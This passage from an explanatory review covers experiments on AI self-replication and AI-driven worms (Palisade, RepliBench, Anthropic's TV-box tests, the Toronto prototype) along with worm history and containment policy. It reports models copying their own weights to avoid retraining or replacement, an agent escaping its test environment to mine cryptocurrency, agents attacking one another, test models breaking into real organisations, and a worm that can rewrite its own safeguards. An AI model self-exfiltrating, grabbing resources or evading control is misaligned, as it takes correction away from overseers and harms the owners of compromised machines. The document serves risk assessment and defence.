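In both studies the agent already had access to the machine it copied itself to, so it did not have to break in. Critics replied that copying files is unremarkable, since computer worms have done it since the 1980s. Security updates stop most worms, but the Fudan models did not have to get past any defences. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* adds that the models were following instructions and could not have done anything without the tools the researchers gave them.

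These objections are right about what the experiments left out. A short script could have copied the same files more reliably, but a script stops at any problem its author did not foresee. The Fudan models often kept going. When files were missing or programs conflicted, they looked for the cause, closed the conflicting programs or restarted the machine. This ability matters much more on a machine the agent has never seen than on one the researchers have prepared.

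### RepliBench and the problem with testing parts

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that test whether a model can obtain resources, steal model weights, install a copy of itself and keep that copy running for a long time. They concluded that the five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the steps in self-replication and were improving rapidly.

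The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They were worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to spread copies across a network, and each copy had to be able to spread further copies. UK AISI cautioned that even a model that passed every separate task might be unable to complete the full process of copying itself.

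A model can pass these tests and still be unlikely to complete several such tasks in a row. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed in 15 of the 20 task families. To pass, it needed more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would pass. An agent with a 7 per cent chance at each of five steps would finish about once in 600,000 tries if it had one attempt at each step, and about 4 per cent of the time if it had ten. A real agent can often retry, but each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it.

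The Fudan and AISI results therefore seem to conflict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the March 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The results conflict partly because the Fudan group asked for a working copy on a machine the agent could already use, while AISI also tested whether the agent could get hold of machines and stay on them. The review finds that neither study showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

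### The Palisade experiment

The Palisade test of May 2026 tested the break-in and the copying together. Air and colleagues gave an agent a single instruction to take over a second machine and install a working model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The numbers below come from the first machine in their series, and the percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to take part.

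| Model | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
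| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing, but refusals are a real obstacle when a model stays on its developer's servers. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and left a working copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs.

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights, not their own. The researchers had placed Qwen's weights on the first machine. These models' results show how well a more capable model can carry out replication, and Air and colleagues use them as a guide to what open-weight models may soon achieve.

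Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It scored 33 per cent, the same as GPT-5.4, but the two models are not necessarily equally skilled, because their tests differed. GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model and worked as a single agent, while the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent. The samples are also small, so the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent.

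The older Claude models could break in but struggled with the later steps. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took over the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights in only 8 and got a copy working in 2. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs and left 29 working copies. On these easy targets, the improvement came almost entirely from installing and starting the model, which is routine work for a system administrator. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this rapid improvement the study's new finding.

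### Four machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make more copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single instruction. The model broke into the American machine, installed its weights and agent software there, and passed on the instruction. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different security flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

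This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would work. If each hop succeeded 33 per cent of the time, three in a row would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. But outside a laboratory, a copy that fails on one machine can try another. A copy that attacked six suitable machines at this success rate would leave two new copies on average, which is enough for the number to keep growing.

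The targets were deliberately weak, with one easy flaw each and no firewall or intrusion detection. They also stored the login details the agent needed where it could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers had set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next target, which meant the agent never had to search for one. Air and colleagues think finding targets would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

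Once a suitable machine exists, defenders may have little time to respond. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. This comparison somewhat understates defenders' chances, because many intruders try to stay quiet and a transfer of 119 gigabytes is hard to hide. But companies that work with AI move large model files between machines every day. The agents also used several ways of moving and setting up the model, so a defender could not rely on recognising a single pattern.

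A separate group, mostly Fudan researchers, has since tested whether models can break into servers under less artificial conditions. In the preprint *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a publicly known flaw, alongside one or three programs without known flaws, and the agent received only the server's address. Success rates ranged from 10.7 to 69.3 per cent. The best models failed mainly because their tools were inadequate or they used them badly, so better tools might raise these rates without a better model.

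The weakness of Palisade's targets is therefore less reassuring than it first seems, because models can also find the vulnerable program among several secure ones. But the Fudan servers had no decoys or active defences, and the agents only had to gain control of one machine and did not move any model weights.

### Fifteen television boxes

If self-replicating AI needs data-centre processors, defenders have fairly few machines to protect. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of advanced models, asked on 12 October 2026 whether household devices would be enough. Its study covers what it calls weight-based replicators, which carry a model's weights from device to device.

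The researchers first tested whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware, including a small hobbyist board, Apple computers and a server chip. An AI replicator with this flexibility could use devices its maker had never considered.

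They then bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split a larger model, Google's Gemma 4 with about 26 billion parameters, across all 15. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, would take 43 minutes. The experiment showed that boxes too small to hold the model individually can run it together, but an agent running at this speed would need a very long time to break into anything.

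Preparing inference was also slow, taking the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. But when the researchers gave new copies the records of earlier copies' attempts, the success rate for this step rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. Successive copies might therefore improve without anyone retraining the model, as long as the records survive the transfer between machines.

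To test the full sequence, the researchers used eight simulated Android devices that let anyone connect and run commands without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model they tested that could complete the sequence without help from a stronger model. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could complete it too.

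But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so holding it would take all the memory of more than 250 television boxes with 4 gigabytes each. The researchers had also made the break-in trivial. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

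Anthropic has shown that a model small enough to run on cheap hardware can do parts of the job of copying itself to other machines, but that a model capable of the whole job is too large for that hardware. As Tom's Hardware points out, Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating by itself across consumer devices. The small models also failed to make good use of a larger model's help when the researchers made it available, so they could not make up the difference that way.

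### How much could a fleet of such devices do?

Anthropic based its estimate of a possible fleet on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them unbranded television boxes. Centrum.cz reports that a fleet of this size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, which works out to about fifteen devices per copy. The fleet's combined computing power would equal that of at most about 40 H100s, the data-centre processors that Palisade used in pairs for its largest model.

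Each copy would have about one three-thousandth of the computing power of an H100. Renting the same computing power as the whole fleet would cost between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. The fleet would therefore have little to sell online, which is how Anthropic suggests a replicator could support itself. It would be useful to an attacker because it would have a foothold in two million homes and be hard to remove.

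Anthropic calls the estimate rough because it rests on one kind of gadget and one past botnet. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, who worked on the study, compared such a worm to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies. It would take days to make each copy, but it would have no central computer for the police to seize. A malicious model spread across fifteen gadgets would also be fragile if their owners kept switching them off, so the number of working copies could be well below 133,000.

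Anthropic bases its warning that such worms may be only months away on how quickly small models have improved. If they keep improving at that rate, they should be able to complete the sequence by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own weights should follow soon after. Continued improvement is plausible, since models of a given size have become much more capable each year. The date is much less certain, because the test behind it used simulated devices without passwords, and a small model that passed it would still have to break into real ones.

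Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told the AFP news agency that the findings were unsurprising and matched other recent work, but that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks the biggest current threat comes from people who use AI to improve their own attacks. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, is more hostile. It argues that Anthropic is building a case for restricting open-weight models, and points out that the one open-weight model that completed the sequence is Chinese.

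Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so its conclusions deserve scrutiny. But its commercial interest doesn't affect whether a television box can run Gemma. Another laboratory could check much of the work cheaply, because the models are free to download and the fifteen boxes cost about $825. Until one does, the success rates remain Anthropic's own figures, measured under conditions it chose.

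### Would an agent copy itself unasked?

An agent would escape on its own initiative only if it had both the ability and a tendency to try. Most of the evidence for that tendency comes from tests that put models under unusual pressure.

In a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that someone was going to replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When then given an opportunity to steal its own weights, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Such tests use stand-ins for the weights and provide the escape route, so they show that a model may try to copy itself under these conditions, but not whether it could succeed outside the experiment.

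Without such triggers, the behaviour seems rare. AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. This is somewhat reassuring, since gaining the ability did not by itself lead models to use it. The reassurance is limited because an evaluation lasts hours or days, and developers are now training agents to pursue goals for much longer.

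AI agents have already taken computing resources they weren't given. In December 2025, scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which three groups of Claude agents had to convert the same program into three different programming languages on one machine. Their goals conflicted, and they began attacking one another for control of the workspace.

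Both cases fit the argument that an agent with an ambitious task has reasons to gather resources and remove obstacles, though neither involved a model installing itself on a new machine. Running a second copy elsewhere could help an agent that is short of computing power finish its task. Researchers don't know whether today's agents would do this in ordinary work, because they have mostly studied models that they threatened or told to replicate.

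### Outside the laboratory

Anthropic said in October 2026 that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*. A counterexample would be a model that had broken into machines nobody had prepared for it, installed and started its own weights there, and produced copies that kept spreading. The Palisade chain comes closest, but the researchers chose its route and targets. No published experiment has shown a model finding suitable machines across the internet, spreading while defenders try to stop it, or surviving for months.

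In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real outside organisations. Anthropic's accounts describe stolen data, deleted records and malicious software, but no model installing a copy of itself on a victim's computer. The cases showed that models under test can reach real machines by accident, and access to such machines is the first thing a model would need to spread copies of itself beyond human control.

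They also showed how easily such an event can go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of tests in which the models had internet access. The company found them only in August, while gathering material for METR. A criminal who released a replicator would keep no such records, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for nuclear tests, which instruments can detect from another continent.

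A replicator would still leave traces. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that it would have to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden, because it must send several gigabytes to each new device, and the devices must then exchange unusual traffic. The download might look normal to an internet provider if the device is a television box, which may receive several gigabytes whenever its owner watches a film. An upload of that size from the box to another home would be much more unusual.

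## What could an AI-driven computer worm do?

Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, are still the best guide to the damage that self-copying software can do, although neither contained AI. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the code and published it in April 2017, and both worms had spread around the world by the end of June.

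### WannaCry and NotPetya

The best known of the leaked exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take control of a machine over the network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link, so a worm with such an exploit can spread very quickly. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each machine, demanded a ransom and searched for other machines to infect. Within days it had hit hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

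The worm's makers had built in an off switch, probably without meaning to. Each new copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it, intending only to track the infections. New copies then got an answer and stopped, seven hours into the attack, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group.

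NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. Inside a network, it spread using the leaked exploits and passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger the patched ones around it. It also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the worm even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

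Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions, with only modest changes to the code, could have caused around $100 billion. These figures are rough because good data on what past worms cost are scarce.

### What a language model changes

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. Analysts can take one copy apart to find which flaws it uses, and anyone who fixes those flaws is safe from every other copy. A worm with a language model could instead examine each machine for weaknesses and write an attack to suit what it finds. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that many of these weaknesses are not software bugs. For example, a software company can't release a patch for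 a password that someone has used for several services.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 100 machines and ten kinds of weakness, each found on a different ten machines. A worm with preset attacks for two of these weaknesses can infect 20 machines, and fixing those two weaknesses stops it. An AI-driven worm that can exploit every kind of weakness, but only on half the machines that have it, could infect 50. If the same two weaknesses were fixed, it could still infect 40.

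The difference is smaller in practice, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords, so patches alone did not stop it either. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. But NotPetya's makers had to decide in advance how it would use those passwords. A worm that contains a model could use a weakness its makers had never thought of, and try something else if its first attack failed.

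An AI-driven worm could also make more victims worth attacking. An ordinary worm can attack each extra victim with almost no added effort or money from its maker, but it works only on machines with the right flaw. An AI-driven worm could tailor its attack to each victim, still with almost no added effort or money. Papernot gives the example of a corner coffee shop. No human attacker would have had time for it, but a worm could use it as a base for attacking a more valuable target.

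In 2024, Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a different kind of AI worm, which infected language models rather than using one to carry out the attack. The worm was a piece of text that spread between AI email assistants. When an assistant processed a message containing the text, it copied the text into messages it sent to other people, whose assistants could then do the same. The worm could spread only among people who used such assistants, but it did not need to take over their computers.

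### Thirty-three machines in Toronto

Papernot's team built a prototype of an AI-driven worm and published the results in June 2026. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes an isolated, simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. Each machine had at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers use. The Toronto worm had to find its own way around the network, whereas the researchers in the Palisade test had fixed the order of the targets.

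The team ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, starting from a single copy with no human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 machines and left working copies of its agent software on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

The worm exploited 70 per cent of the network (23.1 out of 33), not the 73.8 per cent that Guan and colleagues report and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had identified. This small error does not affect the share of machines that ended up with copies, which was 61.8 per cent.

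The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one data-centre processor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, notes that the model dates from 2025, so it was well behind the most capable models by the time of the experiment. Guan and colleagues think earlier tests underrated small models. They believe these models reason well enough to attack a network, and that the software around a model can supply the specialised knowledge it lacks. If they are right, a developer who tests only the model, without such software, may underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

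Only 44 per cent of the model's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most of the failures happened because the model wrote faulty code, even though it had picked the right approach. But after a failure, other copies of the worm could try the same machine again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. The real benefit of retrying was smaller, because attempts on some machines failed repeatedly.

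The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. They let it read public information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A model with old training data can therefore exploit new flaws if it can read about them, which puts organisations that take weeks to install fixes at risk.

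Small devices such as cameras cannot run a language model, so the worm was designed to have copies on weak machines send requests to a model on a stronger infected machine. In the main runs, however, every copy used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided, because they had only 30 processors for the whole project. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing and starting the model on a new machine in 22 of 32 tries. The claim that it can run on stolen computing power therefore combines results from two experiments.

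The researchers also wrote tools that handled most of the worm's installation, because the model kept making errors when it tried to install its own software on unfamiliar machines. With these tools, and with the model intervening when one failed, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had exploited. A criminal would have to write similar tools, but only once.

### An undefended network and a slow worm

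The simulated company was an easy target. Every machine had a weakness the worm could use, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was watching for intruders. On the project's website, Guan and colleagues call the layout a "worst-case flat network", with no internal barriers between machines, and say that even basic barriers would have limited the worm's reach considerably. In most real companies, the worm would have to find a few weak machines among many secure ones, and each failed attempt could set off an alarm.

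The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each attack required hundreds of requests to the language model. WannaCry spread around the world in seven hours. The number of infected machines in Toronto rose roughly in a straight line before levelling off, rather than doubling at regular intervals as in a fast epidemic. A worm that started with a single processor may spread even more slowly, because it would wait longer for the model's answers than one with access to the shared pool.

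The prototype was easier to detect than a criminal's version would be, because the team gave it no means of hiding and did not tell it to try. It left regular traces that monitoring software could look for, such as the same login details used on different machines. The team warns that an attacker could use the same kind of model to avoid detection.

Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name, the details of their tools and the worm's code. They consulted their university and Canadian government bodies before publishing, and are setting up a way for vetted researchers to apply for access. Withholding this information was probably the right decision for this kind of software, but it means outsiders can't easily check the results. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. David Lie, a professor at the same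 university who did not work on the study, called it a "wake-up call" and told her that AI could also help defenders find and fix the same weaknesses.

Some security professionals are less worried. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that "real enterprise networks are messy", and that their old systems and inconsistent settings would make it harder for a worm to spread. He expects attackers to use AI for individual parts of an attack first. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security also saw no reason to panic, though he assumed that some attackers were already working on similar tools. Both work for companies that sell security services and usually do better when customers are frightened, so their restraint deserves some weight.

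Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used the phrase "vendor exaggeration" about Anthropic's later tests of AI worms on cheap television boxes. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), those tests expanded on a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year. Martin's complaint does not apply to the Toronto team, whose members mostly work at universities and have no such product to promote. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously is unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

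The Toronto experiment supports the claim that an AI-driven worm can spread through an undefended network using a small, free model. This is narrower than Amodei's claim, and nobody has shown that such a worm could survive in a defended network. Papernot also stresses that a person has to launch the worm, even if it needs no help afterwards.

### Spreading against cleaning up

A worm that gets loose can cause lasting trouble if it infects new machines faster than people clean the old ones. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a worm on household devices to be slow, with a "doubling time of days". The exact number of days matters a great deal because it affects whether people can clean machines fast enough to keep up.

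Suppose a worm doubles every five days when nobody removes it. Its growth rate is ln(2) / 5, or about 0.139 a day. Suppose also that defenders clean 92 per cent of infections within 14 days. If they work at a constant rate *c*, the share of infections left after 14 days is e^(−14*c*), and setting this equal to 0.08 gives a removal rate of about 0.180 a day. Because removal is faster than growth, the number of copies falls at a rate of about 0.042 a day, halving roughly every 17 days.

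If the same worm doubles every three days, its growth rate is 0.693 / 3, or about 0.231 a day. The same clean-up then leaves a net growth rate of about 0.051 a day, so the number of copies doubles about every 14 days. Clean-up offsets growth when the worm's doubling time is about 3.8 days. A modest improvement in the worm's software, or slightly faster processors in its victims' home computers, could therefore turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one.

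The 92 per cent figure comes from a study of Mirai, malware that first appeared in 2016 and took over routers, cameras and other household devices, largely by trying their default passwords. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a medium-sized European internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned home customers with infected devices to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them, who could reach only a page about the infection and a short list of useful sites until they asked to leave quarantine. Another 40 received an email, and 43 received nothing for two weeks.

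After 14 days, 92 per cent of the quarantined customers were free of the infection, compared with 77 per cent of those who got an email and 74 per cent of those who got nothing. The email had no detectable effect. Most infections disappeared without the provider's help, probably because Mirai stays in a device's working memory and vanishes when the device restarts.

The growth calculation gives a removal rate of about 0.096 a day for the customers who received nothing. The table covers eight weeks for each worm, starting with 1,000 infected devices.

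| Doubling time without removal | Infections cleaned in 14 days | Net growth per day | Infected devices after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 92% (quarantine) | −0.042 | about 100 |
| 5 days | 74% (no notice) | +0.042 | about 11,000 |
| 3 days | 92% (quarantine) | +0.051 | about 17,000 |
| 3 days | 74% (no notice) | +0.135 | about 1.9 million |

Quarantine raises the clean-up rate by only 18 percentage points, but this makes a large difference. The share of devices still infected after two weeks, which can keep spreading the worm, falls by more than two-thirds, from 26 to 8 per cent.

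A result from 40 homes is a weak basis for predicting what would happen across the internet. Sampling error alone means the true rate under quarantine could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 97 per cent. The five-day worm would grow if the rate were 80 per cent, but even the three-day worm would shrink if it were 97 per cent.

The study also covered only infections that somebody had noticed. To find customers to quarantine, the provider relied on a daily list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks abused machines. On a typical day, this list showed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' most sensitive detector found. The provider never notified its business customers of such infections, and they were clean after two weeks in only 58 per cent of cases, perhaps because companies seldom switch their equipment off.

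The rate of clean-up also fell over time, whereas the example assumed a constant rate. Half of the quarantined customers were clean within 26 hours, which would have taken nearly four days at the example's rate. After five days 88 per cent were clean, but the next nine days added only 4 points. Real clean-up was therefore faster than in the example at first and slower later, and a few stubborn infections might keep a worm active after most people had removed theirs.

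An AI-driven worm might also be harder to remove than Mirai. If it saved itself to a device's permanent storage and ran each time the device started, switching the power off would not remove it. It could also return through a different weakness. Çetin and colleagues found that only 5 of 97 customers they had followed from an earlier period caught Mirai again within five months, though test devices in their laboratory caught it again within minutes. They could not explain the difference, so it is hard to know whether another worm would show the same difference.

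There are still plenty of devices to infect. Varun Chandrasekaran, the Illinois engineer who commented on Anthropic's tests, said security on gadgets such as thermostats and home cameras "has historically been very weak", according to an AFP report republished by ETV Bharat. More than 87 per cent of the Mirai infections that Çetin and colleagues traced were on home broadband networks, so internet providers are in the best position to quarantine infections. But they bear the cost, including calls from annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. Çetin and colleagues doubt that providers will do this widely without stronger incentives.

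### When AI helps someone write an ordinary worm

AI could also help a person write a worm like WannaCry, with no language model inside it. Such a worm would be small and fast, and would not need powerful processors on its victims' machines. AI would help produce the weapon without being the weapon itself. Halstead and Righetti set out to measure this danger, focusing on worms that destroy or encrypt data.

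Halstead and Righetti identify the bottleneck as an "elite exploit", one that works on widely used software, spreads without any action by users, and gives the attacker extensive control. They and most of the people they surveyed judged this much harder to develop than the rest of a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. The events of 2017 support their judgment, since the attackers needed only weeks to use the NSA's exploits once these were public.

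Many people might release such a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security has since improved so much that the recent major attacks have come from states. If AI made sophisticated exploits easy to develop, individual hackers could become dangerous again, and hospitals and power companies now depend far more on their computers than they did then.

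To estimate the damage, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. It compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that the models had no safeguards and anyone could download them.

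Halstead and Righetti's own risk model implies that this ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so $5 billion a year could mean a 5 per cent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, with no loss in most years. When they asked respondents directly about the total expected damage from all such worms in 2026, the median estimates rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage that year roughly tripled.

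These numbers assume that AI had reached this level by the end of 2025, so they should not be read as a forecast for 2026. They also come from a small group of people who had all read an early version of the GovAI study, which may have pulled their estimates towards the study's own. The respondents broadly agreed on the scale of the risk, but disagreed a lot about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides, which seems about right.

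The survey also asked about keeping the models on their developers' servers with safeguards, and about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before releasing the weights to everyone. The median respondent thought that either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but opinions varied widely on how much. Several pointed out that safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers. Some doubted that four months was long enough, and others argued that releasing the weights later would undo much of the benefit.

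The median expert forecast that AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative because they think AI will probably get there sooner. At the time of the survey, leading models were good at finding flaws but bad at turning them into working exploits. That changed in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which was dramatically better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has met their definition yet, because when they wrote, Mythos had not been released to the public without strong safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it, but they had not examined Mythos's exploit skills in depth.

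The Toronto prototype spread without any elite exploit, which complicates their account of the bottleneck. It used known flaws and careless settings, a different one on each machine if necessary. This made it slower than WannaCry, taking days instead of hours. A worm like WannaCry built with AI help could do most of its damage before anyone reacted, so defenders would need to have installed the fix beforehand. They would have more time against a slow worm that adapts to each machine, but no single fix would stop it.

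### Military cyber agents

Governments have more money and skill than any hacker, and some have already released worms. In 2025, Timothy Dubber and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that AI agents built for military attacks on computer networks are a credible route to catastrophe. Such an agent could do far more damage than the government that released it intended.

An army using an AI-driven worm in a war would need it to keep working without orders, like a drone that has lost its radio link, because the enemy will try to cut infected networks off from the internet. The worm would also have to hide, spread to other machines and come back after someone removes it. Each of these abilities would also make it harder for the army to stop the worm.

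NotPetya shows that this can happen without AI. Halstead and Righetti say it was designed to confine the damage to Ukraine, yet it disrupted companies around the world and even reached a Russian company. An AI agent could also misjudge what its instructions allow. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests, one model attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. An agent ordered to disable an enemy's electricity grid might decide that its orders also covered a software supplier in a neutral country, particularly if the supplier had access to the grid.

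Stuxnet is the best evidence that a worm's makers can limit the damage it does. It spread to around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, but did little damage on most of them because its makers had programmed it to act only when it found the particular equipment it was meant to sabotage. They also set a date after which it would stop spreading. A government that fears retaliation, or infection of its own networks, has good reason to build in similar limits. No government is publicly known to have released a self-spreading AI agent.

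Stuxnet's limits held because every copy followed the same fixed instructions. The Toronto worm could modify its own source code after taking over a machine, so the researchers checked the infected machines directly rather than relying on its logs alone. An expiry date would be a much weaker safeguard in software that can rewrite the code that checks it.

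## Why is an AI model harder to contain than a physical weapon?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. Treaties, export rules and inspections have helped keep the number low. They work because nuclear weapons require scarce material and large plants that leave detectable traces, and because each weapon can be used only once. Little of this applies to a file of model weights, though running the model still takes hardware that governments can count.

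### What inspectors can count

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes uranium as the key to control in the nuclear era, because states that secured it could enforce rules and limit who else got a bomb. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a file that is scarce only while one organisation has it. Every copy is as good as the original and takes up only disk space. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare uranium with AI chips, and want states to protect the weights as they protect other secrets.

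Because uranium is scarce, inspectors can also keep track of it. If a plant's records show 100 kilograms and inspectors find 92, either 8 kilograms are missing or someone measured wrongly. But a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The owner may not learn of the theft until someone uses the copy, and perhaps not even then.

The need for large plants partly applies to AI. Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which makes the work hard to hide and leaves regulators with few developers to watch. But the finished model is a file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Stolen bomb material can be small too, but a thief can't copy it to make more bombs, as they could copy a model file.

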